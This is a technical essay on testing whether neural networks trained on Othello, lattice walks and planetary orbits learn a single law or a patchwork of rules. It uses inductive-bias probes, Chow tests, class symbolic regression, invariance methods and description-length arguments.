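Vafa and colleagues ran the finite version of the probe in two more domains, Othello and the lattice (the walker on a line, with 2 to 5 positions). They compared a transformer, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). The recurrent and state-space models read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. All five models predicted legal moves 100% of the time on the five-position lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

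On the lattice, the scores were high with two positions and fell as positions were added. The transformer was consistently the worst, perhaps because it has no running summary to update. The next table gives rescaled R-IB and D-IB, with untrained networks of the same design for comparison.

| Architecture | Lattice, 5 positions (R-IB, D-IB) | Othello (R-IB, D-IB) | Othello, untrained (R-IB, D-IB) |
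|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.56, 0.61 | 0.44, 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.62 | 0.71, 0.84 |
| Mamba | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.30, 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.69 | 0.47, 0.90 |

Pretraining the transformer on 20 million games left its R-IB in Othello the same as when it was untrained and lowered its D-IB. For the other four architectures, pretraining raised R-IB and lowered D-IB. The high D-IB of some untrained networks means little, though, because random answers also score 1.

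The scores depend on how much fine-tuning the copies receive. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB; with 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Its answers varied more with more examples, both between boards and within the same board.

Othello networks do much better on other tests. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from their internal features with up to 99% accuracy. The network trained on random games in the 2024 study also scored almost perfectly on compression and distinction. These results don't contradict the probe's result, because a network can track the board well enough to play legally and still rely on something else when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

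### Grouping by legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that these networks extrapolate by grouping together states with the same legal next moves, rather than by board. In Othello, many different boards allow the same moves. On the five-position lattice, the walker can go left, stay or go right from positions 2, 3 and 4, so those three would form one group.

They tested this by splitting D-IB into two scores, one for distinct states with the same legal next moves and one for distinct states with different legal next moves. If the suggestion is right, the first score should be lower, and it was in all ten comparisons. For the transformer in Othello the scores were 0.46 and 0.63, and for Mamba-2 on the lattice they were 0.78 and 0.92. Separately, they fine-tuned a Mamba network to draw the board, and it often drew a wrong board that still had exactly the right legal moves.

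A network that simply confused nearby positions would also produce the gap in the lattice result, because positions with the same legal moves are closer together. Two of positions 2, 3 and 4 are 1.3 steps apart on average, while two positions with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. Comparing positions 1 and 2 with positions 2 and 3 would separate the two explanations, since both pairs are one step apart but only the second pair shares its legal moves. Othello may have the same problem, because boards that allow the same moves probably tend to look alike. The experiment with the wrongly drawn boards is better evidence, because the errors there preserved the legal moves in particular.

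### Does a better score mean better transfer?

The probe would be more useful if its scores predicted how well a network learns realistic new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the ten Othello networks, pretrained and untrained, on three functions of the board: which colour has more tiles, whether black has more tiles in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more tiles along the edge. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported the absolute value of its correlation with performance. These values ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better scores transfer better.

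The published numbers don't support that conclusion. Recomputing the largest correlation from the two tables reproduces the 0.97, but a higher ratio goes with a *higher* error on the new task. Most of the correlation comes from the untrained RNN. Its answers were close to random, so its D-IB was 0.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network is above 5. The untrained RNN was also the worst at the edge task. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.4, still in the wrong direction.

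Pretraining improved transfer for all five architectures on all three tasks. For example, the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour has more tiles rose from 75% to 96%. So the pretrained networks held useful information about the board, even though pretraining had lowered their D-IB.

### What the probe presupposes

The researcher doesn't have to name the network's variables, but does have to supply three other things.

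The probe can show that a network doesn't use a proposed state φ, but it can't find the state the network does use. Vafa and colleagues list this as a limitation. The choice of φ can also be unfair. Vafa and colleagues' Newtonian state for orbits includes the planet's own mass, which doesn't belong in the state under Myhill and Nerode's definition.

Coin-toss labels assume that any function of the state is as likely as any other. Under that assumption, the label of one Othello board carries no information about a board that differs by a single tile, and a perfect D-IB requires unrelated answers for the two. Most useful learners instead predict similar labels for similar boards, so a network that represented the board perfectly could lose points on D-IB for generalising sensibly. This would not explain a low R-IB, since the same board should always get the same answer. The R-IB scores of 0.56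 to 0.70 are therefore the more worrying part of the Othello result.

Only the continuous version uses a distance between states. It compares the network's answers with those of an oracle for which some states are close together and others far apart. These distances depend on the variables and their units.

### Why a correct law in another basis can fail

The equality version does not penalize a network for using unfamiliar variables, such as Keplerian ones in place of Newtonian ones. If we ignore the planet's own mass, labeling each Newtonian state by coin toss also labels each Keplerian state by coin toss.

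The continuous version is different, because its tasks were weighted sums of Newtonian quantities. Such a sum is a straight line in Newton's variables but usually a curve in Kepler's. For example, take planets on circular orbits around the Sun, each at the moment it crosses the X axis, and let the task be the velocity in the Y direction. At 1, 4 and 9 AU the true answers are 6.28, 3.14 and 2.09 AU per year. Give two learners the answers at 1 and 4 AU and ask for the one at 9:

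- A learner that draws straight lines in the velocity predicts 2.09, which is right.
- A learner that draws straight lines in the semi-major axis finds a drop of 1.05 per AU and predicts −2.09, so its planet moves backwards.

Both learners know each planet's state exactly and fit the two examples. The second learner fails only because the task is simple in the first learner's variables. If the task had been the semi-major axis, the first would have failed.

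The distance between two states also depends on the variables used to describe them. On a nearly circular orbit, a tiny push can move the point of closest approach to the other side of the star. The planet's position and velocity hardly change, but the orientation of its ellipse, one of Kepler's variables, changes by 180 degrees.

How much this matters for the published orbit result depends on units that the paper doesn't give. If the six numbers were in AU, years and solar masses, positions would usually differ far more than velocities or masses. Choosing weights that preserve distances would then favour tasks close to a weighted sum of X and Y. Any network that predicts positions needs X and Y, so using Kepler's variables would not be a good explanation for a failure. The coarse coordinate map that Liu and colleagues found in the network's embeddings, or damage from fine-tuning, would be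 more likely causes. If the researchers instead scaled the six numbers to equal size, the velocities and the planet's hidden mass would count for much more.

A fairer continuous probe would use several families of tasks, some simple in Newton's variables and some simple in Kepler's. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with short and long contexts, and these two kinds would be good test cases. If the probe works, each kind should do best on the tasks that are simple in the variables it uses.

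An equality test is also possible for orbits. The network would receive two lists of the same planet's weekly positions, ending at the same moment but starting in different weeks. The planet's final state is identical in both, so every fine-tuned copy should give nearly the same answer to each, whatever variables it uses. Both lists would have to be long enough to reveal the star's mass, or the network would have a worse estimate of it from the shorter one.

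A network could pass any of these tests and still be a patchwork. The working definition also requires the same function g in every context, but whether two histories share a state depends only on φ. Suppose a network tracks position, velocity and the star's mass perfectly, but applies an inverse-square force around light stars and a 1/r force around heavy ones. Two histories that share a state would always get the same prediction, even though the network has no single law.

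## Does one formula, with a few constants per system, serve every system?

Tests of state don't check whether a network applies the same function g in every context. A direct way to check g is to compare the network's predictions across systems:

1. Choose systems that should differ in their constants, such as stars of different masses, and collect the network's predictions at many points in each.
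2. Fit one shared formula to all the systems, with separate constants for each.
3. Fit a free formula to each system, ignoring the others.
4. Turn to systems that played no part in steps 2 and 3. In each, use a few points to set the shared formula's constants and to fit a new free formula, then compare their errors on the remaining points.

If the network applies one law, the shared formula should predict new systems better than formulas fitted freely to each system, because a few points can fix a constant but not a whole formula. If the network is a patchwork, the shared formula should fail in some systems whatever constants we give it, while the free formulas improve as we give them more points. We measure error against the network's predictions, not the truth, so a network with a coherent but false law also passes.

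### Two planets and two moons

Four real orbits show why the constants have to be separate. Two are around the Sun and two around Jupiter:

| Body | Orbits | Semi-major axis a (million km) | Period T (days) | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Sun | 149.60 | 365.26 | 25.10 |
| Jupiter | Sun | 778.36 | 4,332.6 | 25.12 |
| Io | Jupiter | 0.4218 | 1.7691 | 0.02398 |
| Europa | Jupiter | 0.6711 | 3.5512 | 0.02397 |

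Within each system, a³/T² is almost constant, as Kepler's third law requires. Between the systems it differs by a factor of about 1,047, which is the ratio of the Sun's mass to Jupiter's.

Suppose these periods were a network's predictions, and we fit the formula T = c × a^p to them. Fitting c and p separately for each system gives p = 1.4997 for the planets and 1.5005 for the moons, but very different values of c. The shared formula therefore has p = 3/2 and one c per system. If we take p from the planets and set Jupiter's c from Io alone, the formula predicts a period of 3.550 days for Europa, compared with the true value of 3.551.

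Using a single c for all four bodies ruins the fit. The best-fitting exponent for the pooled logarithms is 0.98, and the resulting formula predicts an Earth year of about 595 days. Someone who pooled the systems this way would conclude that the periods follow no simple law.

### The pooled-versus-separate test

A network's predictions contain errors, and separate formulas always fit them at least as closely as a shared formula of the same type. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test of whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. It uses the statistic

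F = [(S_pooled − S_separate) / q] / [S_separate / (N − p)]

S_pooled and S_separate are the sums of squared errors, and N is the number of points. The separate fits have p coefficients in total, q more than the pooled fit. F is usually near 1 if the extra coefficients only fit noise.

Here are a hypothetical network's predictions of the acceleration at four distances from each of two stars. The numbers are base-2 logarithms, with the Sun's pull at 1 AU as the unit, so a power law becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

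| Star | 1 AU | 2 AU | 4 AU | 8 AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sun | 0.025 | −2.125 | −4.075 | −5.825 |
| 4 Suns | 2.175 | −0.075 | −2.125 | −3.975 |

Newton's law would give 0, −2, −4, −6 for the lighter star and 2, 0, −2, −4 for the heavier one. We can fit straight lines in three ways:

| Fit | Coefficients | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One line for both stars | 2 | 8.105 |
| Same slope, separate heights | 3 | 0.105 |
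| Separate slopes and heights | 4 | 0.080 |

Chow's test compares the single line with the two independent lines. F is (8.025/2) / (0.080/4), or about 201, while the 5% threshold is 6.9. The test rejects the single line only because the stars have different masses, so it would also reject the single line for a network that applied Newton's law perfectly.

Comparing lines that share a slope with lines that have separate slopes tests whether the exponent changes. F is (0.025/1) / (0.080/4) = 1.25, well below the threshold of 7.7, so the data give no reason to think that it does. If the network had applied a 1/r force around the heavier star, with the same errors, F would have been about 101.

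### Searching for one formula in many datasets

The F test needs a formula to start from. To find one, Tenachi, Ibata and colleagues (2023), in *Class Symbolic Regression*, extended symbolic regression to many datasets at once. Their program builds candidate formulas that may contain shared constants c, with one value for all datasets, and separate constants kᵢ, with a new value for each dataset i. For every candidate it adjusts the constants to minimise the average of

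(yᵢⱼ − f(xᵢⱼ; c, kᵢ))²

over all points j in all datasets i. The quality of the fit then steers a neural network that proposes the next batch of formulas.

One of their test problems was a damped oscillation, e^(−0.345t) × cos(Φ + ωt), in which 0.345 is shared while Φ and ω differ between datasets. A search on a single dataset failed in all five attempts at every noise level. The search across ten datasets found the formula, but it also had ten times as many points, which may explain some of its advantage.

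A harder problem resembles the orbit study. Tenachi and colleagues simulated 29 stellar streams, which are long trails of stars that follow nearly the same orbit around a galaxy. In each stream

½v² = Eᵢ − Φ(x)

where v is a star's speed, Eᵢ is the energy per unit mass of stream i, and Φ is the galaxy's gravitational potential, the same for every stream. With 1% noise, none of the 16 searches on a single stream found the right formula, while nearly half of the searches on all 29 did. The program gave each stream its own Eᵢ and one shared formula for Φ. Several wrong formulas had fitted individual streams almost perfectly, which is another reason not to read much into a formula from one sample.

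With 10% noise, even the search on all the streams failed. The true formula then improved R² by only about 0.000001 over the formulas the program usually found, which was too little for the search to detect.

Later programs differ in how they combine the errors from different datasets. *Multi-View Symbolic Regression* (2024) fits each candidate formula to every dataset independently. *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (Russeil, de França and colleagues, 2025) compared four such programs. Two, including PySR, add up the errors from all datasets, and the other two use only the error on the worst one. Suppose formula A has an error of 0.01 in nine systems and 0.50 in the tenth, while formula B has 0.06 in all ten. The totals are 0.59 and 0.60, so adding up the errors ranks A higher even though it fails badly in one system, while using the worst error ranks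 B higher. The worst error is the better choice for testing whether a law holds everywhere, and Russeil and colleagues also used it to score the finished formulas.

One of the datasets Russeil and colleagues use records the friction of liquid in six pipes of different roughness. The programs treat each pipe as a separate dataset, but Russeil and colleagues point out that roughness is measurable and should ideally be part of the equation. This suggests a further check on a network, which is to plot the constants fitted to its predictions against the true masses of the stars. If the constants rise in proportion to the masses, the network has found the right context constant. If the constants are scattered, the network may have one formula but be bad at inferring the constant.

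### Invariance across experiments

Statisticians use a similar comparison to look for causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the idea that the relation between an effect and its direct causes stays the same when other things change. The method uses data from several environments, which correspond to contexts here. For every set of candidate variables, it fits a linear formula for the effect and tests whether the coefficients and the typical error are the same in all environments. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. One version uses a test related to Chow's, which fits the formula on all environments but one, predicts the data from the one left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than noise would explain.

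In one example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in experiments where other genes had been knocked out than in ordinary conditions. Once the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, was taken into account, the difference was no longer significant, so YPL273W qualified as a possible cause.

Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2018), in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, applied the idea to chemical concentrations that change over time. They draw two smooth curves through the measurements from each run. Curve A follows the data alone. Curve B must also have the slopes that a candidate model predicts, with the model's coefficients fitted only on the other experiments. The model's score is the average over all runs of

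(RSS_B − RSS_A) / RSS_A

where RSS is the average squared distance between a curve and the measurements. The score is high if the model fits badly or if its coefficients change between experiments.

Pfister and colleagues tested the method on a metabolic network with five experimental conditions and 411 measured metabolites. A rival method that looked only for the closest fit, using ten terms, matched all five experiments better (an error of 0.83 against 0.96). They then refitted the coefficients on four experiments and predicted the fifth. The rival's average error was 2.95, against 1.41 for the model with the best invariance score. A rival model with only three terms did worse, at 3.45, so an excess of terms can't be the only problem. They had chosen the terms of all these models using all five experiments, so the test was not completely blind.

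Both methods require identical coefficients everywhere, which is stricter than the working definition. If we fit acceleration against 1/r², the coefficient is GM, which changes with the star, so Newton's law fails the strict test unless the star's mass is an input. With mass included, the coefficient of M/r² is G for every star. We could apply the strict test to the orbit study because Vafa and colleagues gave their formula search the true masses. But a network that applied an inverse-square force using masses that were off by 20% for some stars would fail the strict test and pass the one that allows separate constants. It's worth running both tests to distinguish a wrong formula from a wrong constant.

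### Carrying one translation to a new system

All these tests assume that the researcher knows which variables to put in the formula. If a network works in an unfamiliar basis, we can test its translation map instead:

1. Record the network's activations in several systems, along with a familiar quantity such as the force.
2. Fit one map from the activations to that quantity, using all these systems together, and then freeze it.
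3. Apply the frozen map to new systems. Allow at most one adjustable constant in each, such as an overall scale.
4. Compare the result with a map fitted from scratch on each new system.

Suppose a network stores a force (x, y) around light stars as (x + y, x − y), as in the graph-network example. A map fitted to light stars turns (7, −1) back into the correct force, (3, 4). If the network stores forces around heavy stars the same way, the same map, kept frozen, works there too. But if it stores them as (x, 2y), the force (3, 4) becomes (3, 8), and the frozen map returns (5.5, −2.5), a force in a very different direction. A new map fitted to heavy stars would still recover every force exactly, so fitting a separate map to each system would not reveal the change.

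Internò and colleagues similarly argue that, within a single orbit, a linear probe has to be one constant matrix for all time steps, because the force vector rotates as the planet moves. The working definition extends this requirement to all systems.

Christou and colleagues come closest to the full test on orbits. They took the networks that they had fine-tuned on a few force labels and applied them, without refitting, to changed versions of the same orbits. The scores are again average cosines between the true and predicted directions:

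| Network | Original orbits | Eccentricity 0.45 | Star twice as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| Relative positions, extra objective | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.413 |

The better network still scored higher, but both lost similar shares of their original scores, about 7–9% with the new eccentricity and 20–24% with the heavier star. So the better network's lead comes more from its higher original score than from better transfer. The loss with the heavier star is a bad sign, because the star's mass doesn't affect the direction of the force. Christou and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to test how the force's size scales with mass.

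Their set-up differs from the four steps above in two ways. They fitted a separate network for each planet and step length, so no single map covered all the systems. They also retrained the whole network, so the result mixes what it had learned from orbits with what it learned from the labels.

### When the map does the work

A flexible map can supply a law that the network doesn't have. If a network only copies the planet's last three positions into its activations, a sufficiently flexible map could use them to work out the acceleration. The map would also work in new systems, because it would contain the physics itself. Testing on held-out systems therefore wouldn't reveal this problem, though it can detect a map that has memorised its training systems.

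Three controls help:

- **Limit the map.** A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix variables, but it can't turn a distance into 1/r².
- **Fit the same kind of map to the raw inputs and to an untrained network.** Only the improvement over both says something about training. Internò and colleagues included the comparison with raw inputs in their orbit replication.
- **Shuffle the targets.** If the map fits the training systems equally well after we randomly swap their forces, it has enough freedom to memorise them.

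Limiting the map too much causes the opposite mistake, because a correct but nonlinear translation then looks like a failure. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) checked for this in vision models. A linear map from a model's frozen activations to physical quantities was less accurate in intense conditions than in moderate ones. Two more flexible maps, a small neural network and a small transformer, also had much larger errors in intense conditions, so the linear map's rigidity was not the main reason for the failure, at least in the one model checked this way.

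### False alarms

The F test assumes independent errors, but a network's errors at neighbouring points of an orbit are usually similar. If each of the eight predictions in the two-star example appeared ten times, as nearly identical neighbours, the data would contain no new information, but F for the change of slope would rise from 1.25 to about 24, above the new threshold of about 4. Leaving out whole systems avoids this problem better than leaving out random points.

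The formula search in the orbit study had no square root or general powers, so it couldn't have written Kepler's third law as a formula for the period. Even if a network applied that law perfectly, the search would have returned a different bad approximation for each range of distances. One remedy is to replace the short formula with a flexible smooth curve that is the same for all systems except for its constants. Formula searches are also unstable on noisy data, so we should compare formulas by how well they predict rather than how they look.

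In the table of planets and moons, a³/T² is 0.1% larger for Jupiter than for the Earth because the exact law contains the sum of the two bodies' masses, and Jupiter's mass is about 1/1,047 of the Sun's. With precise enough data, a system that follows a single law would fail a test that allows only one constant per star. Adding a constant for the planet's mass fixes this.

Peters and colleagues show that we may split one dataset into artificial environments, but only by a variable that the outcome doesn't influence. We can therefore split orbits by the star's mass, but not by the size of the predicted force, because predictions that are too high by accident would end up in the strong-force group and distort its fit.

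### False passes

Contexts that are too alike make a weak test. Peters and colleagues show that more of the wrong models pass as environments become more similar, and that their method identifies no causes when there is only one environment. The five galaxies in the orbit study were random draws from one pool, so for this purpose they count as one environment. GM is always 1 in the orbits of Liu and colleagues, so a network that cannot infer a star's mass could pass any comparison between them, even if more such orbits were added. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives similar advice about training data, which should cover diverse dynamics and not just many starting points.

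If each system has its own constants, they can absorb every difference between systems, so only variation within a system can reveal the form of the law. That variation may be too small. On an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.05, like Jupiter's, the distance changes by about 10% and the force by 22%. A 1/r force with its own constant stays within about 5% of the true 1/r² force throughout the orbit, so we can't tell the two laws apart if the network's errors are around 10%. We would need more elongated orbits, or several planets around the same star.

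A formula with ten adjustable constants per system can fit almost anything. Russeil and colleagues limited most of their programs to two or four constants. The right limit depends on how long a description each constant needs.

### Uses on trained networks

Researchers have mostly applied these tests to measurements and simulations, rarely to trained networks. Nobody appears to have published a class symbolic regression on a network's predictions. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* ran ordinary symbolic regression on true simulation data and on data from a trained network, which helps separate failures of the network from failures of the search.

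*Physics Steering* (2025) found directions in a network's activations that correspond to concepts such as speed and vorticity (local spinning) in one type of fluid flow, then added them to the activations while the network simulated other systems. Adding the vorticity direction changed a simulation of two reacting chemicals, where fluid vortices don't exist. So a direction can affect the simulation of a new system without keeping its meaning there.

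The samples from Vafa and colleagues don't allow the full comparison for their orbit transformer, though it is an obvious candidate. Each galaxy had 1,000 points from a pool that covered up to 1,000 systems. If the points were spread evenly, each system had about one, and any formula with a separate constant for each system can match a single point per system exactly.

A better sample would have about 100 predictions from each of 20 systems, with elongated orbits and stars between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. PySR can now search for one formula with separate constants for each system, so the same program would work. Under Newton's law the formula would be F = kᵢ/r², where kᵢ is GMm for system i. The planet's hidden mass could then no longer explain why the network's formula differs between systems, because a wrong guess at the mass would change only kᵢ.

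## When does a collection of rules count as one law?

The working definition requires a short θ to exclude patchworks written as one function with many conditions, but some patchworks still meet this requirement. Suppose a network applies a 1/r² force around stars lighter than two Suns and a 1/r force around heavier ones. The function "if M is below 2, return GM/r², otherwise return GM/r" covers every star, and its only context constant is M.

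The same trick works for any patchwork. A designer can number the solar systems, write a separate formula for each, and put all the formulas inside one g that reads the system's number from θ and applies the matching formula. If that counts as one law, every network holds one law, and requiring a single g rules nothing out. Because g can contain all the special cases, we must also require it to be short, and we need a way to measure its length.

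The philosopher David Lewis faced this problem in his account of laws of nature, which says that the laws are the axioms of whichever system best balances simplicity and informativeness. *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (2021) illustrates the problem with a predicate F that applies to all things in exactly those worlds where Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism hold. "Everything is F" then carries the same information as the equations in one tiny axiom, so it counts as the best system. Lewis's solution was to allow only predicates that refer to natural properties, such as having negative charge. "Having negative charge or being the Eiffel Tower" would be less natural. A more practical solution for networks is to count the definition of F, or each "if" clause, toward the law's complexity.

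### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues ranked formulas by description length, an idea that goes back to Jorma Rissanen's work in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes it as L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D the data. For rules that run across contexts, we can split it into three parts:

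total = bits for the rule + bits for the context constants + bits for the remaining errors

A formula's length can be measured by the number of bits needed to write it down. The formula search in the orbit study could use ten symbols: +, ×, sine, cosine, exponential, inverse, the two masses, the distance, and a mark for a constant. Choosing one of the ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the six symbols in k × inverse(r × r) take about 20 bits. Specifying each constant's value to about one part in a thousand takes another 10 bits.

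Now take four networks that predict forces in K solar systems with equally small errors, so that the error bits cancel out.

- One applies k/r² everywhere, with its own k for each system. It costs 20 + 10K bits.
- One applies an unrelated six-symbol formula in every system, which costs 30K bits.
- One applies a single law in scrambled variables, like the graph networks that mixed the components of the force. We need a translation map as well. Nine numbers, enough to unmix three components, add 90 bits, for a total of 110 + 10K.
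- One has two formulas, and we need one bit per system to record which of them applies. It costs 40 + 11K bits.

| Systems K | One law | One law plus translation | Two formulas | New formula per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 130 | 62 | 60 |
| 5 | 70 | 160 | 95 | 150 |
| 6 | 80 | 170 | 106 | 180 |
| 20 | 220 | 310 | 260 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,020 | 1,110 | 1,140 | 3,000 |

Using a new formula for each of K systems takes 20(K − 1) more bits than using one law for all of them, and this gap grows without limit as K increases. An unfamiliar law takes 90 more bits than a familiar one, however many systems there are. An unfamiliar basis therefore differs from a patchwork because we specify its translation only once, whereas context-specific rules require more bits for every new context.

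The network with two formulas needs a description barely longer than that of a single law. If the star's mass decides which formula applies, a single "if" clause can replace the labels, and the extra length also stops growing as systems are added. Description length therefore measures unity as a matter of degree. It separates a network that needs two rules for a hundred systems from one that needs a hundred, but it doesn't distinguish a small fixed patchwork from a law with a long translation. To distinguish those, we have to look at how the rules join.

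### The price of errors

Real networks make errors, and a shared formula usually leaves larger ones than separate formulas do. Wu and Tegmark (2018), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, price an error u at

½ log₂(1 + (u/ε)²) bits

where ε is the precision that we care about. For errors well above ε, halving an error saves one bit. Suppose we have 100 predictions per system. A separate formula for one system costs 20 bits, so it pays for itself if it makes the typical error there about 13% smaller. With 10 predictions it would have to make the error four times smaller.

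With 10,000 predictions, an improvement of 0.14% is enough to justify extra rules. No trained network follows a formula that exactly, so with enough data the bit count will always favour some extra rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes the related point that exact equations are too strict to define world models in real networks, but loose ones admit networks that mix a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. It cites studies of Othello networks that found both a world model and heuristics. So it's more informative to report both the bits that the best single law saves compared with no law and the further bits that extra rules save.

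We should count the bits needed to describe the network's predictions, not its parameters. At 32 bits each, the orbit transformer's 109 million parameters take up about 3.5 billion bits, whatever rule they implement. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the relationship between parameter count and effective complexity as unclear, and recommends prequential coding, which doesn't require encoding the model itself. A learner predicts each item before seeing it, we count the bits needed to encode the item given that prediction, and the learner then trains on the item. We could give such a learner the network's predictions one system at a time. If the network applies one law, the bits needed for each new system should soon fall to roughly the number needed to specify one constant. If every system has its own rule, the number should stay high. The result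 still depends on the choice of learner, which takes the place of the choice of symbols.

### Which language?

The bit counts in the table depend on the ten symbols. Adding an eleventh that means k/r² would shorten Newton's law from 20 bits to 3.5, but adding one that stands for a whole patchwork would make the patchwork just as short, which is the same trick as with F.

No language can give every predictor a short description, though. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, which is about a million for 20 bits. A language that gives one patchwork a short description has fewer short descriptions left for other rules. If someone fixes the language before looking at the network's predictions, it could have a short description for that network's particular patchwork only by luck.

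The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits how much description length depends on the choice of language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given dataset differ by at most a constant c that doesn't depend on the dataset. This is because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. The interpreter is a translation map between the languages, and again its length is counted only once.

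This settles the comparison only for large K. Changing the language can shift each total by up to c, and so the gap between them by up to 2c. If an interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a little over a thousand characters, the gap of 20(K − 1) bits is large enough that no change of language can reverse it only when K is above 1,001. With 20 solar systems, someone could choose a language in which the patchwork is shorter. Grünwald lists this among the reasons why the idealised version isn't usable in practice, since for small samples the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. His practical version uses a restricted language chosen with knowledge of the domain.

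For a network trained on orbits, we could fix two or three such languages in advance, for example one with Newton's variables and one with Kepler's, and do the count in each. If the results differ, there are too few systems to decide. The five solar systems in the test of language models would be far too few.

### The AI Physicist

Wu and Tegmark built a learning program on these ideas, called the AI Physicist, and tested it on worlds that are patchworks of rules. In each world, a ball moves inside a square and bounces off the walls. Each of the square's four quadrants has its own physics: free motion, uniform gravity, a spring-like force, or electric and magnetic fields. The program has to predict the ball's next position from the last two, without being told where the borders are or how many kinds of physics there are.

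This program works in stages. Each of its theories has a function that makes predictions and a classifier that identifies where the function applies.

1. It trains several theories at once. For each data point, it takes the harmonic mean of their errors as the loss, which rewards specialists. If two theories have errors of 0.01 and 1, the loss is 0.0198. Halving the larger error only brings it to 0.0196, while halving the smaller one brings it to 0.0100. So each theory improves fastest where it is already best.
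2. It simplifies each theory, for instance by replacing 1.99999999 with 2, and keeps a change only if the total description length falls. In one quadrant with gravity, this cut the prediction function from 212.7 bits to 55.6 and left xₜ₊₂ = 2xₜ₊₁ − xₜ + 0.010882, with a similar formula for y.
3. It looks for theories from different worlds that are the same law with different constants. It groups formulas of similar description length, keeps those in each group that share the most common structure, and replaces any number that varies between them with a parameter. One group, with lengths between 48.86 and 55.63 bits, became xₜ₊₂ = 2xₜ₊₁ − xₜ + p₁, which is uniform gravity with an adjustable strength.
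4. It stores its theories and tries them first in each new world.

The merging step uses description length only to sort the formulas into groups. Unlike the simplifying step, it doesn't check that the merged theory is shorter. The saving would also be small by this measure, which counts only the numbers in a formula and not the operators and variables. Of the 55.6 bits above, about 50 encode the two gravity constants, which every region needs anyway, and only about 5 belong to the shared form.

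Wu and Tegmark compared the program with an ordinary neural network and with a "newborn" version that had no stored theories. These are the results on 40 worlds, mostly medians:

| | Ordinary network | Newborn | AI Physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Points assigned to the right region | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Worlds solved | 0% | 90% | 92.5% |
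| Bits in the prediction functions | 11,339 | 199 | 199 |
| Training passes to reach an error of 0.01 | 95 | 83 | 15 |

A world counted as solved only if the agent recovered every whole number and fraction in its laws exactly, and every other number to within 10⁻⁴. Stored theories made little difference to final accuracy when data were plentiful. But on 40 further worlds, with only 10% of the data, the AI Physicist's error was about 1,400 times smaller than that of the newborn, which started without stored theories.

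The setup made the program's task easier, because the next position inside each quadrant is a linear function of the last two and the prediction functions were linear networks. The scores also leave out points near borders and bounces. On a harder problem, a double pendulum in two electric fields, the newborn version usually found the two regions, assigning 91% of points correctly against 77% for the ordinary network. But its prediction errors were about as large as the ordinary network's, and it solved none of the cases exactly.

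### Regimes of one law

Textbook physics also contains rules that apply only in some regions. A small sphere that moves slowly through a fluid meets a drag force proportional to its speed, while a fast one meets a force proportional to the square of its speed. These look like two rules with an "if" between them, but engineers write them as one:

F = ½ρAv² × C(Re), with Re = ρvD/μ

Here v is the speed, D the sphere's diameter, A its cross-section, ρ the fluid's density and μ its viscosity. The Reynolds number Re is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. When Re is far below 1, the drag coefficient C is close to 24/Re, so one factor of v cancels and the force is proportional to v. When Re is between about 1,000 and 200,000, C stays between roughly 0.4 and 0.5, and the force is proportional to v². Between these two ranges, C varies smoothly with Re.

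The two simple rules cross at a Reynolds number of about 55. In water, a sphere 1 mm wide reaches that number at 5.5 cm per second, and a sphere twice as wide reaches it at half that speed. So the law determines where one rule replaces the other for every size of sphere and every fluid.

A pendulum is a simpler example. For small swings, its acceleration is proportional to the angle θ, and the period doesn't depend on the size of the swing. The full law has sin θ in place of θ, and the two are nearly equal when θ is small. The true period is longer than the small-swing formula gives by 0.2% for swings of 10° to each side and 18% for 90°, and it is 2.4 times as long for 170°. Tests of video models on pendulums vary the amplitude for this reason. In the ten-symbol language, with the angle in place of the distance, the full law covers every swing and is one symbol longer than the small-swing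 rule, which adds 3.3 bits. A patchwork would need a second formula and a threshold, and the threshold alone would take 10 bits.

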